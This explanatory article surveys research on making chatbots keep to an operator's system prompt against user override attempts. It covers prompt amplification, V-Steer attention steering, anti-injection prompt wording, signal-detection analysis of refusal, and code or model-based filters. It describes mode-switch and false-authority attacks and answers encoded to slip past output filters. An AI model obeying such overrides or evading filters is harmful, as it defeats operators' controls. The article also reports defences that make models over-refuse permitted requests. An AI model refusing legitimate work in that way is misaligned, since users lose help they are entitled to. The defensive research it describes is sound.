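A more serious side effect of a later version is that models accept fewer of the questions they should answer. *Steer Model beyond Assistant* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compares the operator's prompt with a generic one, such as an instruction to be a helpful assistant, instead of with no prompt. The researchers tested this version on assistants that should answer questions on one subject and refuse others. Without amplification, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 98.9% of on-topic questions and refused 17.9% of plain off-topic ones. At a strength equivalent to *γ* = 2, it accepted 72.5% and refused 60.6%, and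 at *γ* = 3 it accepted 43.9% and refused 80.7%. The researchers describe acceptance of on-topic questions as stable, but their results show that it fell in all five models.

### Steering the hierarchy inside the model

Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, intervene in the model's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each head takes a weighted sum of "value" vectors, one per earlier token, and the software keeps these vectors in memory while the model writes its reply.

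Their method, V-Steer, works in three steps:

1. The software runs the model once on the whole prompt and records the most likely first token of the reply.
2. For each head, it calculates how strongly the system prompt's rule and the user's conflicting instruction each push towards that token.
3. Where the user's instruction pushes harder, it multiplies the stored values for the rule by 3.5 and those for the user's instruction by 0.25. The model then writes its reply from the edited values.

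Three models with 7 to 70 billion parameters followed the system prompt less than 18% of the time on Geng and colleagues' formatting conflicts. Steering raised this to between 70% and 92% and added only about 1% to the time per token. When the system prompt told the models that they must always follow the rule, they followed it at most 32% of the time.

V-Steer's results were weaker under attack. On IHEval's gatekeeper tasks, it raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 15.2 to 39.1, while a version of the model trained on the RealGuardrails data scored 85.5. When there was no attack, steering lowered the gatekeeper scores by about eight points.

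V-Steer requires the conflicting words to be identified. In the formatting tests, the software could find them by matching known patterns, but a real operator cannot predict how a student will phrase a mode claim. A simpler version strengthens the whole system prompt and weakens the whole user message. It was nearly as effective in most of the formatting tests, but it cut Llama's score on a general knowledge test from 66.1 to 57.6, because the user's message also contains the question. Weakening the message by only a quarter limited that loss to 1.9 points and still raised compliance from 6.8% to 60.6%.

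V-Steer also made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to defer to claimed authority. When a chief executive's rule conflicted with an intern's, the model followed the chief executive's 42.1% of the time before steering and 14.9% after. But the researchers specified which instruction to weaken, so the experiment does not show that the method can recognise a false claim of authority.

### What a line against overrides changes

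Many operators can change only the wording of the system prompt, but wording can make a large difference in a particular application. *To Protect the LLM Agent Against the Prompt Injection Attack* (2025) compared five ways of telling a model how to treat a user's text and found attack success rates from 21% to 95%. The best version explicitly defined the boundaries of the user's input. This protection may not last, however, because *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defensive prompts that stop a fixed set of attacks fail once attackers adapt to them.

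A line that forbids overrides could help in either of two ways. The model might get better at telling forbidden requests from permitted ones, or it might just refuse more of everything. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, separated these effects with signal detection theory, a method from psychology. Let *H* be the share of harmful requests that the model refuses and *F* the share of harmless ones. Then

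*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

*c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 10% becomes −1.28. A higher *d′* means the model separates the two kinds of request better, and a lower *c* means it refuses more readily.

Suppose a chatbot receives 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests, and its operator wants it to refuse more of the harmful ones.

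| Chatbot | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 80 | 10 | 2.12 | 0.22 |
| Readier to refuse | 90 | 20 | 2.12 | −0.22 |
| Better at telling them apart | 90 | 4 | 3.03 | 0.23 |

An operator who counted only refusals of harmful requests would rate the last two chatbots equally, although one refuses five times as many harmless requests as the other.

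Gupta and Tanwisuth tested 72 system prompts on 13 models. Some prompts prioritised refusing, while others prioritised answering, asking for clarification or ranking instructions. The choice of priority affected *c*, a model's bias towards answering or refusing, far more than *d′*, its ability to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Making the prompts more explicit and adding a default for uncertain cases lowered the average *c* from 0.51 to 0.36, but raised the average *d′* only from 2.36 to 2.41. With these average values, a model would refuse 80% of harmful requests instead of 75%, and 5.8% of harmless ones instead of 4.6%.

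Prompts about ranking instructions raised the share of replies that explicitly deferred to a higher-ranking instruction from 1.3% to 9.1%. The judge saw only the replies, so this figure measures how often models mentioned priority, not how often they respected it. The refusal results for the newest models, such as GPT-6 Astra, are also based on at most 30 requests each.

These findings concern harmful requests, whereas an operator's rule itself defines what the model should refuse. In Lei and colleagues' test of single-subject assistants, the same formulas show that the added reminder raised *d′* for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite only from about 1.5 to 1.7, so nearly all the extra refusals came from greater readiness to refuse. For Llama-3.3 70B, the reminder raised *d′* from about 0.9 to 3.1, so that model became better at telling disguised off-topic questions from proper ones. The amplified prompts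 that Dong and colleagues tested lowered *d′* for Llama-3.1-8B from about 1.4 to 0.7.

An operator who adds a line forbidding overrides should therefore test it on permitted requests as well as on attacks. If the tutor now withholds answers from students who claim an examiner mode, but also refuses to switch to a practice quiz, the line may only have made it refuse more requests in general. Listing the changes students are allowed to make might help more than a stricter prohibition, because it gives the model information it would otherwise lack. Instructions to ignore override attempts also raised compliance in IH-Benchmark, but compliance alone doesn't show which of the two effects was responsible.

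### Enforcement outside the model

Operators can enforce rules in ordinary code, which users cannot override with a prompt. If a shop's assistant can issue refunds, the operator can have a program check each amount against the customer's order before any money moves. A customer who claims administrator rights may get the model to approve a refund, but the program still checks it using the order, not the conversation. For a real administrator mode, the application can check a staff member's login, then load a different system prompt and connect more tools.

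| Restriction | What ordinary code can do | What still depends on the model |
|---|---|---|
| Refund limit | Block payments above the limit | Explaining the limit to the customer |
| Staff-only mode | Check the login and load the right prompt | Following that prompt |
| Confidential information | Keep it out of the conversation | Nothing, if the model never receives it |
| Banned words or maximum length | Search or count, and reject a reply that fails | Writing a reply that passes |
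| No answers to set problems | Search the reply for the stored answer | Not revealing the answer in other words |
| One subject only | Block obvious keywords | Recognising disguised questions |
| Patient, encouraging manner | Almost nothing | Nearly all of it |

Rules about words and length are the easiest to enforce outside the prompt. Mu and colleagues found that a list of banned words made their handwritten tests much harder for models, but a few lines of code can find an exact word every time. The tutor's rule can be only partly enforced this way. The operator can leave the answer out of the prompt, but the model can solve the algebra itself. A program that looks for "*x* = 4" will miss a reply that says *x* is half of eight, or one that works through every step but the last.

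An operator can use a second language model as a filter when code cannot judge a text. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark for prompt injection, includes a defence that uses two text-screening models, Qwen Guard and Llama Guard, to check whether a passage is meant to override an assistant's instructions. That check makes sense for web pages, which should not contain orders for the assistant. But a chat user may legitimately ask for a different mode, so a filter on user messages must be given the operator's rules. The filter can also make the same kinds of mistakes as the model it protects, including refusing too much.

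An output filter can help against mode-switch prompts if it receives only the draft reply and the operator's rule, because the user's claim about a new mode then never reaches it. It can still miss an answer that the user has asked the model to disguise, for example by encoding it.

Tone and teaching style are the hardest to enforce from outside the chatbot because they have no clear point of failure. A hint can be too generous for one student and too vague for another, and the right encouragement depends on what the student has just tried. A second model could score each reply for patience, but the operator would then be relying on that model's judgement. Methods that act on the chatbot itself are more useful here. When Dong and colleagues told Qwen-2.5-14B to write like someone of a given age, its text missed the target by an average of 3.4 school grades. Amplifying the system prompt reduced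 the gap to 1.8.
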